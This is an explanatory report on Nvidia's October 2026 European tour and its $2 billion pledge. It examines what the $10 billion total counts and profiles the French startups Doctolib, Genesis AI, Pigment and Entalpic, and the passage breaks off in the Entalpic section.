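# Nvidia's October 2026 announcement of a further $2 billion in European AI investments

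## What Nvidia announced in October 2026

Nvidia, an American company based in Santa Clara, California, designs the chips and software that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use to build AI models. Its main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Its market value in October 2026 was about $5.7 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week*). ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines and Europe's most valuable listed company, was worth about $700 billion in July. On 13 October Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened a European tour in Paris by saying that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of new European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year. He visited London, Stockholm and Berlin over the following eight days. During the tour he announced share purchases, a donation of computing, a startup hub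 and a good deal of new hardware for sale.

### Chips, compute and shares

Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Training an AI model is similar. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly multiplies grids of these numbers together, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU, which has thousands of small arithmetic units, does them much faster than an ordinary processor with a handful of quick ones. A large model still needs many GPUs working together. The French developer Mistral AI trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 of them, according to Dina. Nvidia therefore sells whole machines as well as chips. One of these, the GB200 NVL72, links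 72 GPUs so closely that Nvidia called it "one giant GPU" in its account of Huang's Paris keynote in June 2025.

The industry calls this capacity compute. Running a finished model takes compute as well as training it, because each answer requires more of the same arithmetic. Nvidia calls a data centre built to train and run AI models an AI factory. Developers who do not want to build one can rent from a neocloud, a company that buys GPUs, often with borrowed money, and hires them out. *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of CoreWeave, in which Nvidia has invested.

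Two more terms come up in nearly every speech Huang gave on the tour. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt; Mistral planned to publish those of Large 4 on 27 October. Huang and much of the press call this "open source", a looser use of the term, since a fully open-source release would normally also include the training code and information about the data. Sovereign AI, as Basu defines it, means that each country controls its own AI models, data and supporting infrastructure so that it doesn't depend on American or Chinese technology companies. European leaders had taken up the theme well before October. In June 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron called building AI infrastructure "our fight for sovereignty", as CTV News' *Nvidia's pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders* reported.

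An equity stake is a holding of shares in a company. If the company issues new shares, the buyer's money goes to the company. If an existing shareholder sells, the money goes to that shareholder. A valuation is the price that such a deal implies for the whole company. For example, an investor who pays €36 million for 1% of a business values it at €3.6 billion. That was the valuation of Doctolib, a French medical booking platform, when some of its existing shares changed hands in April 2026. Dina notes that it was 38% below the €5.8 billion at which Doctolib had raised money in 2022. A valuation can therefore fall by more than a third without any money leaving the company, and a large valuation is weak evidence of how much an investor has just put in.

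Doctolib's chief executive, Stanislas Niox-Château, said that Nvidia would be a minority shareholder without a seat on the board, according to a report by the news agency AFP carried in lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d'IA* (2026). By contrast, Nvidia had announced in September that it would take outright control of Hugging Face, a Franco-American AI platform, for $12.9 billion.

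Nvidia has cash to spare, and a stake in a company such as a booking platform may simply gain value. But Butcher (2026), in *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups*, argues that the purchases also serve the chip business. A startup that Nvidia backs is likely to build its products around Nvidia's technology. And because the United States keeps high-end chips out of China, Nvidia has to cultivate buyers elsewhere. His examples from the London stop are fairly persuasive. Riverlane uses GPUs in its work on quantum computers, and Hiverge's software improves algorithms for uses including faster AI training. This is a columnist's interpretation of Nvidia's motives, though, and Nvidia has not given this explanation itself.

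Nvidia has only recently begun investing on this scale. According to Dina, its equity holdings, which are in companies that buy its chips, reached $99 billion by July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. In Europe, Butcher counts 14 funding rounds that Nvidia joined in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Some investors worry about circular financing, in which a supplier funds companies that then buy its products.

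### The pledge of 13 October

Huang had made a vaguer promise in Paris in June 2025, when he said "We are going to invest billions in here" and that Europe needed "to move into AI quickly", CTV News reported. The October announcement added a specific number and a deadline.

Reports of the October pledge differ slightly, in ways that affect what would count as fulfilling it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* reports that Huang told an event in Paris that Nvidia planned to announce $2 billion of investments within the next week, on top of the $8 billion it had invested in Europe over the past year. Dina reports the same sums and timing, and attributes the $8 billion figure to Bloomberg. According to an AFP report in lecourrier.vn, Huang told journalists that Nvidia invested "at least" $8 billion last year and intends to spend $2 billion more this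 year.

Anyone could check by 20 October whether Nvidia had announced deals within a week, whereas a commitment to spend money within the year gives it until the end of December and does not require it to name recipients by any particular date. Huang may well have said both, one on stage and the other to reporters. All three accounts paraphrase his remarks about the money and quote him directly only on other subjects, such as "Europe needs to get in the race". The one-week version has the better support, and it fits the deals he announced over the following days.

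Huang started with four companies that afternoon: Doctolib, the best known; Genesis AI, a Franco-American robotics startup; Pigment, which sells planning software to businesses; and Entalpic, which uses AI to look for new materials for the chemical industry. AFP reported that Nvidia gave no amounts for any of them. Huang did not itemise the $2 billion either, so his Paris remarks do not show what share of it the four companies account for or who was to receive the rest.

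Dina guessed that the deals would be announced at Nvidia's Berlin conference, almost exactly a week later. They were instead announced in the days before it, and Huang gave a running total in his speech there on 21 October. He said that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year and had announced stakes in 14 startups in the last week alone, according to trend.at's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026). That total is consistent with adding the $2 billion to the $8 billion, but it does not show which companies Nvidia invested in or how much it put into each.

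### The tour, stop by stop

- Paris, Tuesday 13 October: the October pledge, stakes in four startups, and a meeting with Macron at the Élysée Palace.
- London, Wednesday 14 October: stakes in five startups, and a donation of computing to British researchers.
- Stockholm, Thursday 15 October: a supercomputer with backing from Swedish industry, and the startup hub.
- Germany, Monday 19 October: an exchange with Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whom Huang urged to go easier on regulation.
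- Berlin, Wednesday 21 October: the keynote speech at GTC, Nvidia's conference for developers and investors.

The Paris date is secure. So is the keynote date, since NVIDIA had advertised the speech for 21 October at the Tempodrom, a concert hall, during a conference that ran from 20 to 22 October. The evidence for the London date is indirect. Butcher, writing on the Thursday, mentions sums that were "circulating on Wednesday", and Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026) appeared soon after nine on Wednesday morning, Greenwich time, so the donation was public by then. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, dates the donation to 15 October, which must be a day late. For the Merz date, the source is Basu, who wrote on Wednesday 21 October that Huang had spoken to the chancellor on "Monday". The Stockholm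 date is the least certain of the five, because AFP only listed the stop between London and Berlin, which supports the order but not the day, and Basu describes it without dating it.

Huang treated most of this as a show. Basu reports that in Paris, holding a glass of whisky, he joked that he was "the biggest VC in Europe" (a VC, or venture capitalist, invests in young companies). In London, Basu writes, Huang announced the stakes from the stage of a converted church, shouting "I am giving you money!" at one founder after another like Oprah Winfrey.

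After the Élysée meeting, Nvidia posted on X that Huang and Macron had discussed its investments in French AI, open source and AI safety. Macron went further in his own post, quoted by lecourrier.vn, writing that Nvidia had committed to supporting a Franco-German initiative for open research in Europe. Neither Nvidia nor Macron gave an amount or explained in these posts what the support would consist of.

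In Berlin, Huang spoke to a larger audience of some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists, McHugh (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*. He talked more about factories and robots than about startups. He pitched what the industry calls physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and machines, and named Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi as partners.

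### Shares, donations, premises and sales

Much of what Huang announced on the tour was ordinary investment in Europe, in which Nvidia paid money and received shares. He also gave computing away and presented products that he hoped Europeans would buy, sometimes in the same speech. Coverage of the tour can give the impression that all of this was investment, but the three should not be added together.

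The share purchases are the simplest investments, since Nvidia pays for part of a company, but they are also the least transparent. The four Paris stakes and the five in London make up nine of the 14 that Huang counted in Berlin, assuming that he included them all. Nvidia did not disclose the size of any of the London stakes either, and Butcher points out that one of those five companies is based in the United States. He writes that "astronomical amounts" were going around in London, none of which Nvidia had confirmed.

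The amount of the British donation, by contrast, is public, and no shares change hands. Nvidia promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years, $250 million in all, for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some autonomy. Carrillo explains that researchers will get access through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that a portion goes to Imperial College London and two new research laboratories, and most of it to the wider research community. The donation is closer to a gift in kind than to the investment described in that headline, because the $250 million is the value put on computing time and laboratories cannot use it to pay salaries.

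The Stockholm hub offers startups shared premises, which may be worth a lot to a small company but are very hard to compare with a purchase of shares.

Nvidia's Berlin announcements were mostly about hardware, and when Nvidia sells hardware, Europeans pay Nvidia rather than receive its investment. Huang presented a ready-made computing centre that arrives in a box like a shipping container. McHugh reports him saying that it would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. Nvidia also presented a package for governments and companies interested in sovereign AI, which combines its chips with a new family of open-weight models. trend.at also reports on a two-legged robot for research laboratories, about 1.4 metres tall and 43 kilograms in weight, which Nvidia developed with the German company Agile Robots. It also describes Hyperion, a ready-configured system for self-driving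 vehicles that Volkswagen, Volvo and Mercedes are to adopt. The Swedish supercomputer is probably another hardware sale. Basu describes its backers as the country's industrial elite, which suggests that Swedish companies are paying for a machine that runs on Nvidia's technology.

A single deal can fall under more than one of these headings. According to AFP, Niox-Château said that Nvidia's capital would let Doctolib hire faster and speed up work on its own AI models, including a health assistant for patients. He said Doctolib would use Nvidia's chips, computing power and open software for this work. Some of the money may therefore return to Nvidia as revenue, either directly or through any data centre Doctolib rents from. Outsiders cannot work out how much because no figure has been published for the stake or the chips.

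## What the $2 billion and $10 billion figures count

During Huang's October tour, Nvidia named 13 startups it was backing but did not say how much it was investing in any of them. The only figures available are the totals in Huang's speeches: $8 billion and a further $2 billion in Paris, then, in Berlin, nearly $10 billion for the past year. These totals agree fairly well, but it is hard to say what they count because Nvidia has used the same figure both for money it has invested and for money it intends to invest.

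### Plans, deals, commitments and payments

An investor normally plans to buy shares, then announces the deal once the two sides agree on the main terms, often before the lawyers have finished the contract. Once signed, the contract is a commitment the company can enforce, though it may depend on conditions such as a regulator's approval. The investor pays last, sometimes in instalments. Until the money arrives, the startup can't spend it and the deal can still collapse. Companies also use "commitment" for any public promise, whether or not anyone has signed a contract.

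On 13 October the $2 billion was a plan. Hürriyet Daily News wrote of "planned deals", and Huang promised to announce them within a week, which he could do before Nvidia had transferred any money. The wording of reports on the stakes he then named suggests that Nvidia had not completed those deals. Tech.eu wrote in its headline about the four French companies that Nvidia was "to invest". Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, called the five London stakes "planned UK investments". Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*, drew on a post on Nvidia's blog and reported that the company "intends to invest in" Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace.

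A day after Stanciuc's article, however, trend.at listed Agile Robots and Reflex Aerospace among the German companies in which Nvidia already holds shares. Nvidia may have owned some shares before October and be buying more, or trend.at's wording may be imprecise.

The $8 billion is probably closer to money paid, since Huang used the past tense for it, but this relies on his word. It is less clear how much of the twelve-month total has been paid. In Stanciuc's account of the blog post, the four German stakes are part of a "nearly $10bn commitment in Europe". The next day in Berlin, Huang said that Nvidia *had invested* nearly $10 billion over the past year. These statements can't both be exact. If the total includes the German stakes, and Nvidia still only intended to buy them on 20 October, then Nvidia had not yet paid some of the money that Huang described as invested on 21 October.

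*בעשרות מיליארדי ד'* (וייזברג, 2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, fits this mixed reading best. It describes "investments and commitments" of close to $10 billion to support European companies and institutions. The twelve-month total is best understood as money paid plus money promised, in proportions that Nvidia has not explained in any of these statements. If Nvidia had paid all of the $8 billion and none of the $2 billion, about four-fifths of the total would be spent, but that split is a guess, and Huang didn't give one.

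Companies can report these categories separately. At the Berlin summit where Huang met Merz, a business initiative called Made for Germany published an estimate of €2.9 trillion to €4.1 trillion in possible investment by 2035. EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an estimate of potential, not a pledge. Made for Germany separately puts its 147 members' planned investments in Germany from 2025 to 2028 at over €850 billion, and says more than €200 billion of that was already spent in 2025. A similar breakdown from Nvidia would answer most of the questions about its own figure.

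### The totals given in Paris and Berlin

The Berlin figure came after a week in which Nvidia announced the new deals. The simplest explanation is that it is the sum of the two Paris figures, not a further $10 billion.

The reported figures don't quite match. AFP reported Huang as saying that Nvidia had invested "at least" $8 billion, and 鲍, in *英伟达黄仁勋欧洲行*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, put the coming investments at more than $2 billion. Those add up to more than $10 billion, not slightly less. Somebody probably rounded, since $7.8 billion and $2 billion, for example, would produce all the headlines. If so, the totals are reliable only to within a few hundred million dollars.

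In the Berlin speech, as quoted by trend.at, Huang gave the $10 billion figure and then, in a separate sentence, mentioned 14 startups in which Nvidia had announced stakes during the last week alone. The summary accompanying trend.at's report wrongly combines the two, stating that Nvidia has put $10 billion into 14 startups. Huang had already counted $8 billion of that money by the day he named the first four of those startups, so the 14 stakes could account for at most the $2 billion he promised that day.

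The companies are too small for $10 billion to be the right figure. Spread over 14 startups, it would average $714 million each, but Riverlane, one of the five in London, was worth a little over $400 million when it raised money in 2024, according to Butcher. Even the correct figure, $2 billion, looks high for some of them. Divided equally, it would give each company about $143 million, while Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge had together raised somewhat less than $200 million before Nvidia invested, by Butcher's figures. Most of the $2 billion therefore probably went to larger companies elsewhere, or the figure includes things other than these stakes.

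Other outlets made different mistakes with the same number. Pires (2026), in *Nvidia investe nove mil milhões na Europa e apoia quatro startups alemãs*, treated the $10 billion (€8.9 billion) as money that Nvidia will invest in Europe, although by Huang's account the company had already invested most of it. The article's web address is even less accurate, since it translates as support of 9 billion for four German startups. Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) called the total a "pledge" in its headline, which also suggests, less strongly, that the money is still to come. The Globes headline gives the figure as "tens of billions" of dollars, but the summary below it gives close to ten billion.

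Four French companies, five from the London event and four German ones account for 13 of the 14, if Huang included them all. The fourteenth could be Swedish, since the tour also stopped in Stockholm, but this is speculation. The 14 European funding rounds that Nvidia joined in 2025 are a separate count. The figure of more than 12,000 partnerships, also from the Berlin speech, covers business relationships of all kinds and has no sum of money attached.

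### Looking for the $10 billion

Checking the total from outside would mean listing every European deal in the twelve months to October 2026 and adding up what Nvidia itself paid or promised. Most of the large published figures are unsuitable for this, either because they cover deals outside those twelve months or because they include other parties' money.

The biggest plan is for AI factories in Britain. On 16 September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it was working on them with CoreWeave, Microsoft and the data-centre company Nscale, and that the companies would build and operate them by the end of 2026. Technology Magazine's *AI Investment* puts the infrastructure plan at £11 billion, or about $15 billion, with contributions from both Nvidia and its partners. Nvidia's total for all of Europe is $10 billion, so it cannot include all of the British plan.

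Two days later Nvidia committed £2 billion ($2.7 billion, according to Technology Magazine) to British AI startups (NVIDIA, 2025). The venture capital firms Accel, Air Street Capital, Balderton, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court were to join it. This is a much better candidate because the release describes the £2 billion as Nvidia's commitment, but it came about a month too early.

The joint project with Deutsche Telekom falls within the period. The two companies said on 4 November 2025 that they would soon launch a €1 billion ($1.1 billion) industrial AI hub in Germany, as AFP reported in SpaceDaily's *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom unveil 1-bn-euro AI industrial hub* (2025). That sum is the cost of the whole project, and Nvidia's part may be anything from a large contribution to a sale of chips.

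Germany is the only country for which Huang has given a total. In Berlin on 20 October, he said that Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in the country over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so the figure needs confirmation from a stronger source.

| Date | Deal | Country | Published amount | Within the twelve months? | Source |
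|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | AI factories, with partners | Britain | £11 billion ($15 billion), partners included | No | NVIDIA; Technology Magazine |
| 18 September 2025 | Startup commitment | Britain | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) | No, by about a month | NVIDIA |
| 4 November 2025 | Industrial AI hub with Deutsche Telekom | Germany | €1 billion ($1.1 billion), Nvidia's share unclear | Yes | SpaceDaily |
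| Year to 20 October 2026 | All German investments, by Huang's count | Germany | Nearly $1 billion | Yes | EconoTimes |
| 13 to 20 October 2026 | October pledge, including the stakes in 13 named startups | France, Britain, Germany | $2 billion, not itemised | Yes | Dina; Stanciuc |
| Date to be established | Stake in Mistral AI | France | Nvidia's part to be established | Unclear | 鲍 |
| Dates to be established | Stakes in Wayve, Synthesia, Basecamp Research and Ineffable Intelligence | Britain | To be established | Unclear | Butcher |
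| Dates to be established | Stakes in Black Forest Labs and Neura Robotics | Germany | To be established | Unclear | trend.at |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The German total presumably includes some of the German stakes, and the October pledge certainly includes some of them.

Dina reports that Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, the largest round by any European technology company. 鲍 adds that Nvidia has invested in Mistral. The €3 billion came from all the investors together, and Nvidia's share, if it took part in that round at all, could be a small fraction of it. Entering the full €3 billion in the table would account for about a third of the twelve-month total, but could overstate Nvidia's investment.

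Apart from Huang's own totals, the table lists no amount that clearly came from Nvidia, went to a named European company and falls within the twelve months. None of the nearly $10 billion can therefore be matched to a specific deal in the table. Accepting the German figure on Huang's word would leave roughly $9 billion unmatched.

This is a poor result, but it does not mean that the money is missing or that the prices are secret. The table leaves out several companies that could account for large amounts, including Nokia, Nebius, Nscale and Poolside. A proper reconciliation would start with those companies' announcements, then turn to Nvidia's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia has to list its holdings of shares that trade in the United States every quarter, which helps with listed companies. The filings mostly combine stakes in private startups into totals, so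 the startups' own announcements are a better source for those.

Huang was probably not counting spending by Nvidia's partners, at least in Germany. He claimed "nearly $1 billion" for the whole country, but the full cost of the Deutsche Telekom hub alone is $1.1 billion. This is mildly reassuring evidence that the $10 billion does not consist mainly of data centres that other companies are paying for.

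### What counts as European, and as the past year

Compiling a deal-by-deal list would still require deciding which deals to include. Huang spoke of investments "in Europe", while McHugh reports the $10 billion as going to European "startups and partners". Nvidia's own choices during the tour suggest that it defines a European investment broadly in some cases and narrowly in others.

The largest doubtful case is Hugging Face, which French entrepreneurs founded but which has its head office in New York. Nvidia announced its $12.9 billion takeover of the company in September, well within the twelve months. The price is more than the entire European total, so Nvidia must have left out all or most of it. Nvidia may regard Hugging Face as American, exclude takeovers it has not completed, or count only minority stakes. Counting the takeover as a European investment would give a total more than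 twice as large as Huang's.

Nvidia has been less strict with smaller companies. It presented Genesis AI, which is also Franco-American, as one of its four French investments. In London it described Boltz, which builds AI models for drug discovery, as "a London-based AI startup founded by MIT researchers". Butcher found that every funding database and the coverage of Boltz's own launch place it in Boston. Reclassifying Boltz would probably change the total very little, since the first substantial money it raised was a $28 million seed round. But it would reduce the count of European startups from 14 to 13, and the discrepancy shows that Nvidia's label is not enough to classify a company.

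McHugh's "partners" could also include listed companies such as Siemens or Nokia. If Nvidia bought existing Nokia shares on a stock exchange, the money would go to the seller, perhaps a Canadian pension fund, and none of it would reach Finland. A reader who hears "invested in Europe" will probably assume that a European company received the money. A count should also use the price Nvidia paid for shares rather than their current value, because otherwise a rise in the share price would look like new investment.

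Nvidia announced its £2 billion investment in British startups 25 days before the start of the twelve months leading up to Huang's Paris statement, so a strict count by announcement date leaves it out. The omission matters because the investment is worth $2.7 billion, more than a quarter of the total. A count by payment date would include some of it, because Nvidia did not pay the full £2 billion on the day of the announcement. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes the investment in the present tense, as something that "is bringing new capital" to Britain. In AFP's version of the Paris remarks, Nvidia invested the $8 billion "last year" rather than over the past twelve months. If Huang meant the calendar year 2025, the British commitment falls within that period.

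Nvidia might also be counting some of the money twice. Butcher writes that the five London stakes build on the 2025 commitment. If Nvidia is paying for them out of that £2 billion, part of the $2 billion announced in October 2026 is money it had promised to British startups 13 months earlier. Butcher doesn't say this, and "builds on" could just mean that one announcement followed the other.

Instalments create a similar risk. Suppose Nvidia agrees to put $500 million into a company, pays $100 million on signing and will pay the rest when the company meets certain targets. This year's total rises by $100 million if Nvidia counts payments, or by $500 million if it counts commitments. Either method is fine if Nvidia uses it consistently. But if it counts the full commitment this year and the later payments next year, it will report $900 million for a $500 million deal. The company may also never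 receive the later payments if it misses its targets.

Nvidia's five-year gift of computing to British researchers is a real example of staged support. The twelve-month total may include the gift, because universities are among the recipients and the Globes summary mentions institutions as well as companies. If so, the gift could add the full $250 million, one year's $50 million or, if Nvidia counts only what it has already delivered, almost nothing.

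### The sums beside Nvidia's revenue

These uncertainties are all small relative to Nvidia's revenue. In November 2026, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the company had taken in $115.8 billion in one quarter, which is $1.27 billion a day over 91 days. The $2 billion October pledge equals about 38 hours of sales, and the $10 billion twelve-month total equals about eight days.

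Comparing the $2 billion with a record quarter's revenue makes the pledge look slightly smaller. Growth of 103% means that revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was about $57 billion, and at that rate Nvidia would have needed more than three days to take in $2 billion. For the $10 billion, a full year of revenue is a fairer comparison. If each of the four quarters fell between $57 billion and $115.8 billion, the year's sales were between $228 billion and $463 billion, and Nvidia's European investments were between 2% and 4% of that total. Revenue is still more than Nvidia has available to buy shares, because it has to pay its suppliers and staff first.

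Dina calls the European sums modest by Nvidia's standards and mentions that the company put $30 billion into OpenAI in a single payment in February 2026. That is 15 times the $2 billion October pledge and three times the $10 billion Huang claims for Europe in a year.

The $2 billion that Huang promised in Paris is what Nvidia earns in 38 hours, but it is a large sum by European standards. It is nearly three-fifths of the €3 billion (about $3.4 billion at October's exchange rate) that Mistral raised in the largest single funding round by a European technology company.

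## The stakes in four French companies

Huang named four companies in Paris: Doctolib, which sells software to doctors; Genesis AI, which builds robots; Pigment, which sells planning tools to businesses; and Entalpic, which searches for new materials. Genesis AI probably has the greatest need for GPUs, and Entalpic is the only one that might one day help to make them. Nvidia had already invested in other French companies, including Alice & Bob, Gradium and Scintil Photonics, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA*. Nvidia had not given an amount for any of the four new stakes when that article appeared on 15 October, two days after Huang's announcement.

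It is also unclear how far the deals had progressed. BFM Bourse's *Nvidia investit dans quatre startups françaises, dont Doctolib et Pigment* reports that Nvidia was concluding agreements to take the stakes, which could mean the contracts were already signed or about to be. Tech.eu's headline said "to invest", but the line below it said Nvidia "is investing". Slightly later, on 28 October, *Nvidia et Doctolib* (Fernandez, 2026), a post on a Paris web agency's blog, still described the Doctolib investment as planned. The blog is a weak source for a share deal, but AFP also used the future tense for Doctolib. The safest reading is that Nvidia and Doctolib had agreed on the investment in October but not completed it, and the other three deals were probably at a similar stage.

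### Doctolib

Doctolib began in 2013 with an online diary for medical practices. Doctors pay a subscription to manage their appointments, and patients book for free. FrenchWeb's *Nvidia investit dans DOCTOLIB* (2026) recounts that the company had to win over practices one at a time. Doctolib raised its first €1 million from internet entrepreneurs in February 2014, and by that November it had 50 employees and 1,500 health professionals as customers. Later backers include the investment firms Accel, Eurazeo and General Atlantic and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. The company went on to win hospital contracts, help organise Covid vaccinations and sell medical software.

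Doctolib says it now serves about 580,000 health professionals and 100 million patients, according to *NVIDIA investiert in Doctolib und beschleunigt KI-Entwicklung* (Hesse, 2026). FrenchWeb gives 520,000 and 90 million, which may come from an older count.

Doctolib has been expanding from appointment booking, which takes hardly any AI, into work that depends on it. It bought Typeless, a voice-recognition company that grew out of the Swiss research institute Idiap. In May 2026 it bought Medicus Health, a British startup, to enter the UK market for family doctors' software, which two suppliers have dominated for over twenty years. Maddyness' *Doctolib acquires its British competitor and enters the UK market* (2026) reports that Doctolib plans to invest more than £100 million there and to compete with AI-powered tools. Doctolib also has a research project with Nantes university hospital and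 several French and German institutes. Its aims, according to Nantes Saint-Nazaire's *Doctolib launches into artificial intelligence with the CHU de Nantes*, include helping doctors prepare consultations and eventually predicting who is at risk of certain diseases.

Nvidia's money will fund the next stage of this work. Besides the health assistant for patients, Doctolib is developing assistants for doctors and other carers that would handle paperwork and clinical tasks. Niox-Château told AFP that these were a major priority for 2027 and 2028. Doctolib had already used Nvidia's technology for a year before the deal, Hesse notes, and Nvidia will now give it extra help training its own models.

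The number of GPUs that Doctolib will need depends largely on how many people use its assistants. If a tenth of its 100 million patients each asked ten questions a year, Doctolib would have to generate 100 million answers, or about three a second on average, which is a light load. Writing up consultations would take more compute. If a tenth of the 580,000 professionals used an assistant for 20 consultations a day, 220 days a year, it would process about 255 million consultations, each with much more text than a patient's question. Doctolib would also need GPUs to train the models. It is likely to use compute regularly, but its main business is selling software to medical practices, and it has nothing obvious to offer the chip industry.

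Nvidia's stake does not give it access to patients' records. According to Fernandez, Doctolib says that it alone controls the health data. Doctolib's privacy documents from July 2026 list Amazon's cloud service and S3NS, which works with Google Cloud, among its hosts, but do not list Nvidia as a host or processor of the data. A dispute over Doctolib's own use of the data began before Nvidia announced its investment. In August, Doctolib launched a research programme that uses the personal data of its 50 million users (presumably those in France) to improve care with AI, and the French Human Rights League was among those who objected, AFP reported in lecourrier.vn.

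### What Nvidia may have paid for Doctolib

Doctolib is the only one of the four companies with a recent valuation for comparison. It was valued at €3.6 billion in April 2026, down from €5.8 billion in 2022, through what Dina calls a secondary sale (a sale of existing shares). The company's own cash was unaffected, but its shareholders lost value on paper. Shares bought for €10 million in 2022 would have been worth about €6.2 million at the April valuation, if the number of shares had stayed the same.

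The lower price starts to matter to Doctolib when it issues new shares, because existing shareholders then give up more of the company for the same amount of cash. Suppose it raises €200 million. If investors value the existing business at €5.8 billion, the company is worth €6 billion once the money arrives, and the new investors own 3.3% of it. If they value it at €3.6 billion, the total is €3.8 billion and the new investors own 5.3%.

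Neither Nvidia nor Doctolib has published the amount invested, the percentage acquired or the valuation, according to Fernandez. The €3.6 billion figure is the most recent, so it is the natural starting point for a negotiation, but a secondary sale is an imperfect guide to the price of new shares. Sellers who want cash often accept a discount. They may also be selling ordinary shares, whereas investors in a funding round usually negotiate extra rights, such as getting their money back before other shareholders if someone buys the company cheaply. Both factors would push Nvidia's price above €3.6 billion. But Doctolib may have accepted a lower price in return for Nvidia's engineering help. A valuation between the two published figures, nearer the lower one, seems the best guess, though there is no direct evidence for it.

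Niox-Château plans to use the investment for hiring. Money paid to departing shareholders couldn't fund that, so Nvidia must be buying at least some new shares. In the remarks AFP reported, he did not mention other investors joining the deal.

A small shareholder without a board seat can still have influence through its contract. Fernandez lists possible terms, including commercial commitments, an observer's seat at board meetings and a veto over certain transactions. Nothing about such terms was public on 21 October. The most interesting would be a promise to buy a certain quantity of Nvidia's products, because it would directly affect whether the money returns to Nvidia as sales.

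### Genesis AI

AFP gave no valuation for Genesis AI, Pigment or Entalpic, and did not say whether Nvidia was investing alone or as part of a larger round. Without a price or a percentage, it is impossible to estimate even roughly what these stakes cost.

Genesis AI wants to build general-purpose robots. 金融界's *力推开源AI！黄仁勋欧洲行敲定20亿美元投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists four parts to its work: foundation models, data-collection systems, simulation and the robots.

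A conventional factory robot follows a path programmed by an engineer. If a component lies two centimetres from its usual place, the gripper misses it. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks. In robotics, such a model typically takes in camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the rack". It produces a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the model uses new images to correct the rest. This cycle repeats several times a second. Developers usually start training the model by having it imitate recorded demonstrations.

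This requires many recordings, so data collection is a large part of the job. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but robotics companies have no comparable supply of data on joint angles and grip forces. They have to produce it, for example by having a person steer a robot remotely or wear sensor gloves, which yields about an hour of data per hour of work.

Simulation is much faster. A physics program calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it move, collide and slip, and GPUs can run thousands of copies at once. If 4,000 virtual robots practise at normal speed for a day, they accumulate almost 11 years of experience. But a simulated cup never behaves exactly like a real one, so developers vary the friction, weights and lighting between copies to keep the model from relying on conditions that exist only in the simulator. They still have to test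 the result on real machines. Soft or slippery objects are especially hard to simulate well.

Making its own hardware may help Genesis AI with both problems. A model trained on data from one robotic hand can perform poorly on another with different fingers or sensors. A company that designs the hand can record data on the same hand it sells and build a simulator to match it.

Genesis AI's connection to the chip industry is therefore as a customer, and it is likely to use many GPUs, first to simulate and train and later to run the finished model in or near each robot. Nvidia sells chips for each of these stages, and robots were central to the physical AI that Huang promoted in Berlin the following week. Genesis AI's own customers would presumably be businesses, but they would be buying robots or the work robots do, with software as one component.

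### Pigment

Pigment is the most conventional software company of the four. Its product helps businesses make decisions about finance, sales, staffing and operations. According to 金融界, it can also forecast results and simulate scenarios. Many companies do this kind of planning in spreadsheets, which become hard to manage when several departments keep their own versions.

Planning software can calculate, for example, whether a company would gain or lose money in the first year by hiring 40 salespeople. They would cost €80,000 a year each, or €3.2 million in total, and the company expects each to bring in €300,000 a year once trained. If training takes six months, they bring in €6 million in the first year and the company gains €2.8 million. If training takes nine months, they bring in €3 million and the company loses €200,000. A real plan contains thousands of linked assumptions like these,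 and the software recalculates the whole plan when a manager changes one.

AI forecasting models can estimate the inputs, such as next quarter's sales, from past data. Language models can respond to a manager's request for a scenario in ordinary words and explain the result. Neither changes the underlying calculation, which is mostly addition and multiplication that an ordinary processor handles well. Pigment therefore probably needs few GPUs, and it could meet most of that need by paying for access to another company's language model.

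This makes Pigment a more logical choice if Nvidia wants to get AI into ordinary offices than if it mainly wants to sell chips directly to the companies it backs. Le Monde Informatique writes that Nvidia wants to support practical uses of AI in a range of sectors, including business software, as well as to spread its own computing technology. If finance departments use AI models every day, whoever runs those models will often use Nvidia's GPUs. Pigment may also simply be a promising investment.

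### Entalpic

Entalpic works on materials at the atomic scale and is particularly strong in designing surfaces and interfaces (the boundaries where two materials meet) for chipmaking and future electronics, according to 金融界.

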